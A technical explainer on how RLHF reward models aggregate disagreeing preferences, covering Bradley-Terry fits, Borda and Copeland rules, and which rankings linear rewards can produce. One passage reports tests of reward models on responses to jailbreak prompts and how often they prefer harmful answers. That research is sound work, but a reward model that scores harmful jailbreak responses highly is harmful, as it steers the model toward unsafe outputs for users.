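The two methods can also differ when the majority prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, option b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. Everyone who values b at 1 values a at 0. Expected utility ranks a first (6, against 2.8 for b and 2 for c), and 60% of people prefer a to each alternative. But the BT fit ranks b first, because b beats c 90% of the time. The defence of the Borda count as a measure of strength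 of preference fails here, because a's supporters care far more than anyone else.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the orders agree. The BT fit ranks options by expected utility if each option's utility varies around its mean according to the same well-behaved distribution, independently of the other options. This condition may hold when the variation comes from careless mistakes, but usually won't when it comes from opposing values.

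### The 2023 experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data. The options were numbers a between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 always had utility a, while an option at or above 0.8 had utility 2a or 0, depending on a coin flip hidden from the learner. Every option's expected utility is therefore a, so the options near 1 are best. The average win rate is a + 0.1 below 0.8 and a/2 + 0.05 from 0.8 upwards. It drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, so the options just below 0.8 score highest. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda count instead of expected utility.

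The second experiment used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as the reward model. The data came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so the reward model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To make the standard a hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

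They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful response.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the 25.1% to Borda-style averaging, in which a harmful answer can still score well if it is very helpful. The result is compatible with this explanation but doesn't test it, because they didn't compute Borda scores for these responses and most ways of combining the two standards would produce a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%. The synthetic experiment is a better test of the theorem, though it was designed to nearly meet the theorem's conditions.

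The proposed remedy was a reward model that predicts a range of possible utilities for each response, so that disagreement produces a wide range. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of the range reduced the preference for harmful responses to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in another. Helpfulness accuracy was about 66% in both.

### Unequal numbers of comparisons

The theorem doesn't require equal sampling. Halpern and colleagues prove it for any procedure that draws both responses independently from the same distribution, with the Borda score measured against responses from that distribution. Sampling two responses from one language model meets this condition, but selecting pairs that look informative, or always comparing a new model's responses with an old one's, generally doesn't.

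In the five-voter example, suppose annotators compare A with B w times as often as each of the other pairs, and the win rates stay the same. Setting the derivatives to zero gives A and B equal rewards when w = 2. B ranks first for smaller w, and A for larger w. A developer can therefore reverse the order by collecting more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, even if no voter's preferences change.

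Noothigattu and colleagues give a starker example, in which a beats c in 6 of 10 comparisons, c beats b in 100 of 101, and nobody compares a with b. Although c has won 104 of its 111 comparisons and a only 6 of 10, the BT fit puts a first, ahead of c by log(6/4), or about 0.41. This seems reasonable, because almost all of c's wins are against b, which is weak. If people's choices followed a BT model, correcting for the strength of opponents in this way would recover the true rewards, and therefore the Borda order that equal sampling would have produced. Given enough data, unequal counts change the ranking only when the BT model is wrong, which is usually the case when annotators disagree.

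BT can override majorities even when every pair is compared equally often. Noothigattu and colleagues illustrate the failure with a dataset in which a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The fitted rewards are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the counterexample as relying on the different numbers of comparisons. But b still comes first with equal counts and the same percentages, because its average win rate is about 65% and a's is 60%.

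### One label for each pair

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite failing many standards of social choice theory, because datasets usually contain only one label for each comparison. A second label would double the cost. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses, so every recorded win rate is 0 or 1. A response's Borda score is then the number of opponents it beats, which is also its Copeland score. They conclude that reward learning satisfies PMC and always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

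The proof needs a repair because it sets the derivatives to zero, which requires a finite minimum. No finite minimum exists in the cases the theorem is about, because a Condorcet winner never loses under these labels. Adding the penalty on large rewards ensures a finite minimum, and the conclusion then holds.

A more serious problem is that when a pair has only one label, that label counts as the majority. The theorem guarantees that the ranking is consistent with the recorded labels, but not with the majority of the population they came from. Suppose a developer has each pair in the five-voter profile labelled by one voter, chosen at random each time. B always beats C, and A beats each of the others with probability 60%.

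| Recorded result | Probability | First place |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C | 36% | A |
| A beats B, C beats A | 24% | Three-way tie |
| B beats A, A beats C | 24% | B |
| B beats A, C beats A | 16% | B |

B comes first 40% of the time and A 36%, although A is the Condorcet winner among the voters. The expected number of wins is 1.4 for B, 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C, which are the Borda scores divided by five. With a hundred responses instead of three, each response's share of wins would usually be close to its average win rate in the population. Single labels therefore give a noisy version of the population's Borda ranking, so the two results that Dong and colleagues cite side by side are compatible.

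The assumption also poorly matches how some data is collected. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of an early RLHF project, in which labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. If one person ranks the whole set, the labels can't form a cycle, and the reward model only has to reproduce that person's ranking. Disagreement between people then affects the reward only through what the model learns across prompts.

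### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

A developer who wants to follow the population's majorities can collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority label. Xiao and colleagues call this Copeland RLHF. The BT theorem still applies, but each pair now counts as a complete win for one response, so the fit ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. For the five voters, A has two wins, B one and C none, and with λ = 0.1 the rewards are about 1.76, 0 and −1.76.

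If all voters have complete rankings, this satisfies both PO and PMC. It also requires a judgment on every pair. The loss that Xiao and colleagues propose drops tied pairs, which makes the sampling uneven. Counting a tie as half a win for each response avoids this problem.

Majority labels discard the size of each majority, so a vote of 51 to 49 has the same effect as a unanimous one. But they show that the Borda count isn't the only voting rule available to someone with comparison data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give points for position, only the Borda count can be computed from pairwise win rates. Plurality, for example, also requires knowing which response came first on each ballot. The Copeland rule can be computed from win rates, but it doesn't score by position.

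Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments deliberately use majority labels and treat disagreement as noise. Xiao and colleagues go further and argue that their method matches standard practice on many public datasets, but they count a single label as a majority of one. The distinction between majority and individual labels may also help explain a conflicting claim in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which likens training a reward model to finding Copeland winners. Its example contains only unanimous preferences and exact ties, for which Borda and Copeland scores are the same. The scores can differ when preferences are split unevenly and no majority vote is taken first.

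### Shared parameters

All these results assume that each response's reward can vary independently, an assumption Siththaranjan and colleagues state explicitly. In a real reward model, the rewards depend on shared parameters, so the derivative of the loss with respect to a single response's reward need not be zero at the minimum.

A very flexible network may come close to the Borda order on responses that annotators compared many times. The theorem guarantees nothing for responses they never compared, and those scores depend on how the network generalises. Many public datasets have only two responses per prompt, in which case the Borda count and majority rule always agree. On such data, any difference between them has to come from parameters that the model shares across prompts. A linear reward with d weights is the extreme case, because its fit has to satisfy only d conditions.

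## What is a linear rank aggregation rule?

A linear rank aggregation rule is a voting rule that works within a model called linear social choice. Ge and colleagues built this model around the fact that linear rewards may be unable to produce some rankings.

The model has m candidates, each with d known features. Each voter has their own parameter vector θ and ranks the candidates by the resulting linear reward. Nobody observes the voters' parameter vectors, only their rankings. The rule takes these rankings and must return one that is feasible, meaning that some parameter vector produces it without ties. (Without the ban on ties, θ = 0 would be compatible with every ranking, because it gives every candidate the same reward.)

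The ballots must also be feasible, which makes it harder to show that a voting rule breaks the restriction. If voters could submit any ranking, they could all submit the same infeasible one, and every rule that respects unanimity, including the Borda count, would return it. With feasible ballots, there is always a feasible ranking that respects unanimity, because any single voter's ballot is feasible and agrees with every unanimous preference.

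### Three candidates on a line

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the simplest example. Candidates a, b and c have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive θ ranks them c > b > a, and a negative θ ranks them a > b > c. The other four rankings are infeasible. If the feature is length, the model cannot represent a voter who likes medium-length responses best.

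With a single feature, the only two possible ballots are each other's reverse, so the Borda count returns whichever is more common. It can therefore conflict with linearity only when there are at least two features.

### The geometry

With more features, we can picture each parameter vector θ as a point in d-dimensional space. It ranks a above b exactly when ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ is positive, so the points where a and b tie form a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to x_a − x_b. (A hyperplane is a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3.) On one side of the hyperplane a has the higher reward, and on the other b does.

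Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of candidates has one such hyperplane, and together the hyperplanes cut the space into regions. No pair changes order within a region, so each region corresponds to one feasible ranking. The regions are cones, because multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't change the ranking. Reversing the sign of θ reverses the ranking, so the reverse of a feasible ranking is always feasible.

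Suppose the first feature is politeness and the second is length. Response A is impolite and short (0, 0), B is polite and short (1, 0), and C is impolite and long (0, 1). Their rewards are 0, θ₁ and θ₂. The lines θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 0 and θ₁ = θ₂ divide the plane into six cones, one for each ranking, so all six rankings are feasible.

Adding D, which is polite and long (1, 1), gives a fourth candidate with reward θ₁ + θ₂. D ties with B when θ₂ = 0 and with C when θ₁ = 0, but those lines are already there, so the only new line is θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, where D ties with A. There are now eight cones, so only 8 of the 24 rankings of four candidates are feasible. They correspond to three choices: whether politeness is good or bad, whether length is good or bad, and which of the two matters more. The model cannot represent a voter who likes politeness in long responses but dislikes it in short ones, because ranking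 D above C requires a positive θ₁ and ranking A above B requires a negative one.

If D instead has features (1/3, 1/3), its reward is the average of the other three. D can never rank first or last, but it can rank above or below the middle candidate of the other three. Each of the six orders of A, B and C therefore leaves two places for D, which gives 12 feasible rankings.

### How many rankings are feasible?

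Twelve is the usual number for four points in a plane. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, proved that for points in general position, meaning without special alignments, the number depends only on m and d. His illustration was an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their numerical attributes. Writing Q(m, d) for the number of feasible rankings,

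Q(m + 1, d) = Q(m, d) + m × Q(m, d − 1),

where Q(2, d) = 2 for every d, and Q(m, 1) = 2 for every m from 2 upwards.

To see why, add one candidate to m existing ones. This creates m new hyperplanes, one for each existing candidate the new one can tie with. Each new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, and the old hyperplanes cut it into Q(m, d − 1) pieces, each of which splits one old region in two. Where two new hyperplanes meet, the new candidate ties with two old ones, so those two also tie with each other. The new hyperplanes therefore meet only on old hyperplanes, never inside an old region, so they add regions independently, creating m × Q(m, d − 1) new regions in total.

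For points in a plane, the recurrence gives Q(3, 2) = 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 and Q(4, 2) = 6 + 3 × 2 = 12. With ten candidates there are 3,628,800 rankings, and the number of feasible ones depends heavily on the number of features:

| Features | Feasible rankings of ten candidates | Share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 18,990 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
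| 6 | 557,640 | 15% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

Cover's definition of general position is slightly too weak. It requires only that no three points lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. The four responses at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet this condition but have only 8 feasible rankings, because they form a square, and each pair of parallel sides gives the same hyperplane. *D-dimensional orderings and Stirling numbers* (Smith, 2014) proves the recurrence for generic points, whose coordinates satisfy no special equation, and shows that no other arrangement allows more rankings.

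With at most d + 1 candidates in general position, every ranking is feasible, because d weights are enough to set d reward differences independently. With d + 2 candidates, some rankings are always infeasible, because the candidates can be divided into two groups such that no linear reward ranks all of one group above all of the other. Joseph Bennett, who stated the recurrence without proof in *Determination of the Number of Independent Parameters of a Score Matrix* (1956), gave this reason. When D is in the middle of the triangle, the groups are D and the three corners. For the square, they are the two pairs of opposite corners. The positions of the candidates therefore affect which rankings are feasible, although the number of feasible rankings depends only on m and d.

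With d + 2 candidates, a share of d/(d + 2) of the rankings is still feasible, such as the 80% in the table, so Nasipuri and colleagues overstate the limit when they write that most rankings are unavailable whenever m is greater than d + 1. The feasible share falls quickly as more candidates are added. Cover showed that it equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 tails from m − 2 coins that land heads with probabilities 1/3, 1/4, and so on down to 1/m. In 4,096 dimensions, every ranking of 4,097 candidates is feasible. By Cover's formula, more than half of the rankings of 4,105 candidates are infeasible, and fewer than one in 100,000 rankings of 4,120 are feasible.

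These shares are for a ranking picked at random. A voting rule builds its output from feasible ballots, so its output is probably feasible far more often than a random ranking. The counts show how many rankings are infeasible, but not how often a rule will produce one.

### Testing a single ranking

There are usually too many regions to list, but it is easy to test one ranking. To find out whether c₁ > c₂ > … > c_m is feasible, Ge and colleagues look for a θ that satisfies

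r(c₁) ≥ r(c₂) + 1, r(c₂) ≥ r(c₃) + 1, and so on down to r(c_m).

These are m − 1 linear inequalities in d unknowns. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, either finds a solution or shows that none exists. Requiring a margin of 1 does not change whether a solution exists, because multiplying θ by a large enough number raises any positive margin to at least 1. The same test can determine whether any feasible ranking agrees with every pair in an incomplete list.

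The ranking A > B > D > C of the four responses in the square is infeasible. It requires r(A) ≥ r(B) + 1 and r(D) ≥ r(C) + 1, which add up to r(A) + r(D) ≥ r(B) + r(C) + 2. But r(A) + r(D) and r(B) + r(C) both equal θ₁ + θ₂, so this would mean 0 ≥ 2. For every infeasible ranking, multiplying the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them gives a similar contradiction.

### Linear in the features, not in the votes

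The name is confusing because the Borda count is linear in a different sense. Its scores are sums over voters. A linear rank aggregation rule is linear in the candidates' features, and can combine the votes in any way at all. A rule that always copies the first voter's ballot qualifies. So does one that ignores the votes and always returns the same feasible ranking. (Social choice theorists also call any strict ranking a "linear order", which is a third meaning.)

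Adding up voters' utilities is linear in both senses. As Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, if every voter's utility is linear in the features, then so is any weighted sum of their utilities, and the parameter vector of that sum is the same weighted sum of the voters' parameter vectors. But a voter's ranking only narrows their parameter vector down to a cone.

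The Borda count instead adds up points based on rank, and these points needn't be linear in the features even for one voter. Suppose three candidates have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 10. A voter with θ = 1 has utilities of 0, 1 and 10 for them, but gives them 0, 1 and 2 points. For a single voter, the utilities and points give the same order. With several voters and more features, the total points can put the candidates in an order that no linear reward can produce.

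### How realistic is the model?

Some developers train only a reward model's final linear layer, called the head, and leave the embedding fixed. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results from a linear head on a frozen model of images and text.

Being linear in an embedding is also much less restrictive than being linear in politeness and length. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that extra features can accommodate nonlinear preferences. In the square example, adding a third feature equal to politeness times length makes all 24 rankings feasible, including A > B > D > C. A real embedding has thousands of features, which the network computes from the text in a highly nonlinear way. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that embeddings are rich enough for each person's preferences to be linear in them. They cite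 the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent concepts as directions in their internal space.

Wojtowicz and colleagues provide some evidence about whether individual people fit the model. They fitted linear and quadratic utilities to each person's choices in four datasets, then tested how often the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices.

| Choices about | Comparisons per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, quadratic |
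|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% |
| Chatbot responses | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% |

They conclude that the quadratic model mostly overfits and that linear utilities are usually the better estimate. This is a good reason to use linear utilities when each person answers a few dozen questions, but it doesn't show that people's preferences are linear. The quadratic model had better accuracy and log loss on the kidney data, which has by far the most comparisons per person. On trolley problems, neither model did much better than chance.

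Linearity hardly restricts how responses to a single prompt can be ranked. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds reward models on two versions of the language model Qwen3, whose hidden vectors have 2,560 and 4,096 numbers. Labellers in OpenAI's early project ranked at most nine responses per prompt. A linear reward can rank nine points in general position in 4,096 dimensions in any of their 362,880 possible orders.

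But the same parameter vector θ must be used for every prompt. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* trains on 95,017 pairs of responses, spread over 80,869 groups of questions. Each pair restricts θ to one side of a hyperplane. If there are no more pairs than weights, and the pairs are in general position, some θ agrees with any combination of verdicts. With twice as many pairs as weights, exactly half of the combinations can be matched, and with more pairs the share falls rapidly toward zero. A head on the final layer has 4,096 weights, and there are 23 times as many pairs, so it can match almost none of the combinations. Real verdicts follow patterns that an embedding can capture, so a good fit is still possible. A linear head on the 49,152 numbers that Wang, Wu and colleagues collect from six layers of the same model could match almost any combination on these pairs.

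The model of Ge and colleagues requires voters to rank more than necessary. Its candidates are prompt–response pairs, and voters rank all of them, including responses to different prompts, which annotators never compare. Complete rankings are also unrealistic, but Ge and colleagues point out that this strengthens their negative results, because if a method fails even with complete rankings, the failure can't be due to missing data.

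A bigger problem is that developers often train the embedding too. Wang, Wu and colleagues first adapt the language model to the 95,017 pairs using the BT loss, then freeze it and fit linear probes to its hidden vectors. Adapting the model moves the feature vectors, and with them the hyperplanes, so a ranking that was infeasible before training may be feasible afterwards. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore describe their results as exact when developers train only a linear head on a fixed representation, and approximate otherwise. Even with the embedding frozen, the final reward in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* isn't quite linear, because it averages five scores that are each a logistic function of a linear score. Each of the five alone ranks responses as a linear reward would, but their average may not.

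Generative reward models don't fit the framework because they write out a judgement of which of two responses is better, instead of computing a score from a feature vector. To get a reward from these judgements, *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of the other sampled responses each response beats. If the judgements form a consistent ranking, this count is the response's Borda score on a single ballot.

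## Why can the Borda ranking not always be produced by a linear reward?

If a candidate's features lie between those of other candidates, a linear reward gives it a score between theirs. A short calculation with four candidates proves that the Borda count can give such a candidate the highest score.

### A proof with four candidates

Put A at (3, 0), B at (0, 3) and C at (−3, −3), which makes a triangle, and put O at (0, 0), inside it. Three voters have these parameter vectors and utilities:

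| Voter's vector | A | B | C | O | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 9 | −3 | −6 | 0 | A > O > B > C |
| (−2, 3) | −6 | 9 | −3 | 0 | B > O > C > A |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | −6 | 9 | 0 | C > O > A > B |

All three ballots are feasible, since each comes from a linear reward. O is second on every ballot and gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 points. A, B and C each come first once, third once and last once, so each gets 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 points. The Borda count therefore puts O first, however it breaks the tie among the others.

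No linear reward can do this. O's feature vector is the average of the other three, so for every θ

r(O) = (r(A) + r(B) + r(C)) / 3.

O's reward is an average of the rewards of A, B and C, so at least one of them has a reward at least as high as O's. This means no feasible ranking puts O first. A linear rank aggregation rule has to return a feasible ranking, so it can't be the Borda count, which puts O first.

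Adding a constant to the reward makes no difference, because it raises all four candidates equally. The example also doesn't depend on O being exactly in the middle. If all four candidates move a little, the ballots stay the same and O stays inside the triangle, so it is still a weighted average of the corners.

In a plane, four is the smallest number of candidates for which a linear reward can fail to reproduce the Borda ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a linear reward can produce any reward differences among three candidates that are not on one line, and that it can also reproduce the Borda ranking of three candidates that are. With four candidates, two voters are enough for a failure. If one ranks A > O > C > B and the other B > O > C > A, both ballots are feasible and O wins with 4 points, against 3 for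 A, 3 for B and 2 for C. The version with three voters has the advantage that O also wins every majority vote.

### Corners and compromises

In general, which candidates a linear reward can rank first depends on their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all their feature vectors. In a plane, it is the polygon that a rubber band would form around them. Its corners are called extreme points. Every other candidate is a weighted average of corners, and its reward is the same weighted average of their rewards, so a linear reward reaches its maximum at a corner. Every corner comes first under some θ, because some hyperplane touches the hull only at that corner.

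The Borda count doesn't use candidates' positions in feature space. Halpern and colleagues describe its winner as a compromise that no group of annotators strongly objects to, as opposed to a response with narrower but stronger support. Suppose three responses each argue for a different side of a political question, and a fourth sets out all three positions fairly. Each annotator might prefer the response that takes their own side and rank the balanced one second. If the features record only how far a response leans each way, the balanced response lies between the other three, and a linear reward can't rank it first. If one of the features measures balance, the same response may no longer lie between the others, and a linear reward could then rank it first. So whether a linear reward can favour a compromise depends on the features as well as on the voters.

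The same geometry affects how language models choose words. Many models score each possible next word by the inner product of its embedding with a vector that represents the context. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proves that if a word's embedding is inside the hull of the vocabulary, some word on the hull is always at least as probable, so no context can make the interior word the single most likely one. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) finds that models can have words that are never the most likely, but rarely do in practice. It notes that in the earlier experiments the effect began to fade as the embeddings grew to 200 dimensions.

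A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose each candidate's features are 4,096 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let the parameter vector θ equal one candidate's features. That candidate's reward is the sum of its squared features, about 4,096, while the other candidates' rewards are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about 64. Another candidate would have to be about 64 standard deviations above average to overtake it, so practically every candidate is a corner, even among billions. This estimate is optimistic because real embeddings are less evenly spread and responses to one prompt tend to be close together.

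Even if every candidate is a corner, the Borda ranking can be infeasible lower down. Some developers scale embeddings to equal length, which puts all candidates on a sphere and makes each of them a corner. Take P at (−4, 3), Q at (4, 3), S at (0, 5) and T at (0, −5), all at distance 5 from the origin, and four voters:

| Voter's vector | Ranking |
|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | P > S > Q > T |
| (1, 1) | Q > S > P > T |
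| (−3, −1) | P > T > S > Q |
| (3, −1) | Q > T > S > P |

The Borda scores are 7 for P, 7 for Q, 6 for S and 4 for T. A linear reward that matched this ranking would have to put P and Q above S and T, so the average reward of P and Q, which is 3θ₂, would have to be greater than both S's reward of 5θ₂ and T's reward of −5θ₂. The first condition requires θ₂ to be negative and the second requires it to be positive, so no linear reward can match the ranking. A linear reward can still put either of the joint winners first, so a developer who only wants the best response has less to worry about here than in the first example.

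Nasipuri and colleagues use Gordan's theorem to show that every infeasible ranking leads to this kind of contradiction, in which weighted differences in features sum to zero. In the first example, the comparisons of O with A, B and C have equal weights because (O − A) + (O − B) + (O − C) = 0.

### Majority rules have the same problem

In the three-voter profile, O is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the other candidates by two votes to one. (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.) The Copeland rule, Kemeny's rule and Nanson's method all put O first, and a linear reward can't reproduce any of them on this profile. Plurality rule puts O last because nobody ranks it first. A linear reward can't reproduce that either, because O's reward is the average of the other three candidates' rewards and can't be lower than all of them.

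Ge and colleagues give an example of this kind, with seven candidates and three features. They use it to show that a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair may be infeasible, which is why they require PMC only for feasible rankings. They don't compute Borda scores, but these can be calculated from the ballots. Six candidates lie on the axes at distance 1 from the origin, one in each direction. The seventh, a*, is at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

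| Candidate | Features | Points from the three voters | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a* | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 5 + 5 + 5 | 15 |
| c₁⁺ | (1, 0, 0) | 6 + 4 + 4 | 14 |
| c₂⁺ | (0, 1, 0) | 4 + 6 + 3 | 13 |
| c₃⁺ | (0, 0, 1) | 3 + 3 + 6 | 12 |
| c₃⁻ | (0, 0, −1) | 2 + 2 + 0 | 4 |
| c₂⁻ | (0, −1, 0) | 1 + 0 + 2 | 3 |
| c₁⁻ | (−1, 0, 0) | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 |

The Borda and majority orders are the same, with no ties. Both rank a* first, which a linear reward cannot do because a* is a weighted average of the other six candidates, with weight 7/24 on each of the three positive ones and 1/24 on each of the three negative ones.

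Ge and colleagues also give a version with nine candidates, four features and five voters. One candidate, c*, beats all the others by majority but can never come first under a linear reward. The Borda count again agrees with the majorities and ranks c* first. Every voter ranks c* second, which gives it 35 points. Any rival loses to c* on at least three ballots, so it comes first on at most two and third or lower on the rest, for at most 2 × 8 + 3 × 6 = 34 points. Ge and colleagues conclude that essentially every known voting rule, including the Borda count, needs some modification before it can work with linear rewards.

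For some electorates, though, a linear reward can reproduce the majority ranking but not the Borda ranking. Suppose the voters' parameter vectors are spread symmetrically around a central vector μ, so that for every voter who differs from μ in one direction, another differs equally in the opposite direction. The voters' utility gaps between candidates a and b are then spread symmetrically around the gap under μ. Barring ties, the majority therefore prefers whichever candidate has the higher utility under μ, so the majority ranking is that of a linear reward.

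The Borda order can still be infeasible, because it also depends on the sizes of the majorities. Put L at (−10, 1), R at (10, 1), M at (0, 0) and N at (0, −1). Let both components of the voters' vectors be independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the first around 0 and the second around 1. Most voters thus put a positive weight on the second feature but are evenly divided over the first. The average win rates are:

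| Candidate | Against L | Against R | Against M | Against N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | – | 50% | 54% | 58% | 54% |
| R | 50% | – | 54% | 58% | 54% |
| M | 46% | 46% | – | 84% | 59% |
| N | 42% | 42% | 16% | – | 33% |

M has the highest Borda score, even though it is inside the triangle formed by L, R and N, and majorities prefer both L and R to it. M leads because it beats N by a wide margin, since the two differ only in the second feature, where most voters agree. L and R are higher than M on that feature, but their large differences in the first feature divide the voters, so every majority involving L or R is small.

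### Utilities and percentiles

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove an identity that explains where the nonlinearity comes from. Write u_v(a) for the utility of candidate a to voter v, and F_v(t) for the number of candidates with utility below t for that voter, divided by m − 1. Then

average win rate of a = the average of F_v(u_v(a)) over all voters v.

F_v converts a utility into a percentile, so the Borda count ranks candidates by their average percentile. Expected utility averages the utilities u_v(a) directly, so it is linear in the features if each u_v is. But F_v is usually nonlinear, and averaging nonlinear functions that vary along different directions in feature space generally doesn't give a linear function.

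In the first example, every voter gives one candidate a utility of 9, O a utility of 0, and the remaining two −3 and −6, which correspond to percentiles of 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. For each voter, O's utility equals the average of the other three. But its percentile of 67% is well above their average of 44%, because two of the three are below O and the percentile doesn't reflect how far the favourite is above it. Each candidate's utilities sum to zero across voters, so all four would tie without the conversion to percentiles, and O wins only because of it.

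Adding up the utilities as given is questionable, since doubling a voter's parameter vector doubles their utilities without changing their ballot. But total utility is a linear reward whatever scales are chosen, so it cannot put O first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that if a voter's utilities are roughly normally distributed, the percentile curve is S-shaped. It is steep in the middle, where many candidates have similar utilities, and flat at both ends. The Borda count therefore gives less weight to very high and very low utilities than expected utility does. In their view, this hurts the low-income students in the Pell Grant example but also has a benefit, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

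With two voters, a little calculus shows how restrictive linearity is. Suppose their parameter vectors point along different lines, and there are so many candidates that they fill a region of the plane. Use the two voters' utilities, s and t, as coordinates. The Borda order is the order of F₁(s) + F₂(t), and any linear reward has the form αs + βt for some numbers α and β. For the orders to agree, both functions must trade s for t at the same rate everywhere:

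F₁′(s) / F₂′(t) = α / β for all s and t in the region.

If t is fixed and s varies, the right-hand side stays the same, so F₁′ must be constant. By the same argument, F₂′ must be constant. Both percentile curves are therefore straight lines, which means each voter's utilities are evenly spread between their lowest and highest values.

This condition is demanding, but there are two ways to avoid it. With more than two voters, the curved parts can sometimes cancel. With few candidates, there are gaps between them, so a linear reward may produce the right order even though the Borda scores aren't linear.

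### When the obstacle disappears

In the simplest case, the candidates lie on a line, in a space of any dimension. As with a single feature, the Borda count then returns the more common of two opposite ballots. Plurality rule can fail here. If two voters rank c > b > a and one ranks a > b > c, plurality rule puts b last, although b lies between a and c.

Symmetry can also remove the obstacle. Consider again the four responses at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), for which only 8 of the 24 rankings are feasible. Opposite corners of the square are mirror images through its centre, and reflecting every candidate through the centre reverses every voter's ranking. Each voter therefore gives opposite corners 3 points in total. With n voters,

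Borda(A) + Borda(D) = Borda(B) + Borda(C) = 3n,

where A and D are one pair of opposite corners and B and C the other. This is the only condition that four numbers must meet to be a linear function on the square, apart from an added constant. So a linear reward can always match the Borda scores exactly, and apart from ties the Borda count never returns any of the 16 infeasible rankings.

The same argument works in d dimensions for d pairs of opposite candidates around a common centre, if the lines joining the pairs point in independent directions. The seven-candidate example has this form once a* is removed. The six remaining candidates then have Borda scores of 13, 12, 11, 4, 3 and 2, and the linear reward with θ = (5.5, 4.5, 3.5) reproduces these scores after adding 7.5 to each reward. Without that constant, a* would get a reward of 3.375 and rank fourth, just behind c₃⁺ with 3.5. But if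 the voters also rank a*, the Borda count puts it first. A linear reward can therefore match the Borda count exactly on the candidates that annotators have ranked and still misplace a new one.

A more surprising case is a very large number of candidates spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in three dimensions. Slices of equal thickness cut from a sphere have equal surface area, wherever one cuts them. If u is a voter's parameter vector scaled to length 1, the voter's utilities ⟨u, x⟩ are therefore evenly spread between −1 and 1, and the percentile of candidate x is (1 + ⟨u, x⟩)/2. Averaging over the voters gives

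average win rate of x = 1/2 + ⟨ū, x⟩/2,

where ū is the average of the voters' scaled vectors. This is linear in x. The Borda count here is the same as adding up utilities after giving every voter a vector of the same length, and unless ū is zero, the winner is the point of the sphere in the direction of ū.

A linear reward can't always produce the Borda ranking when the candidates lie on a circle. A voter's percentile for a candidate falls linearly as the angle between the candidate and the voter's vector grows. If two voters' vectors are at right angles, every candidate on the arc between them has the same average win rate, 75%, because moving towards one voter raises a candidate's percentile for that voter as much as it lowers it for the other. A linear reward can give the whole arc the same value only by giving every candidate the same value.

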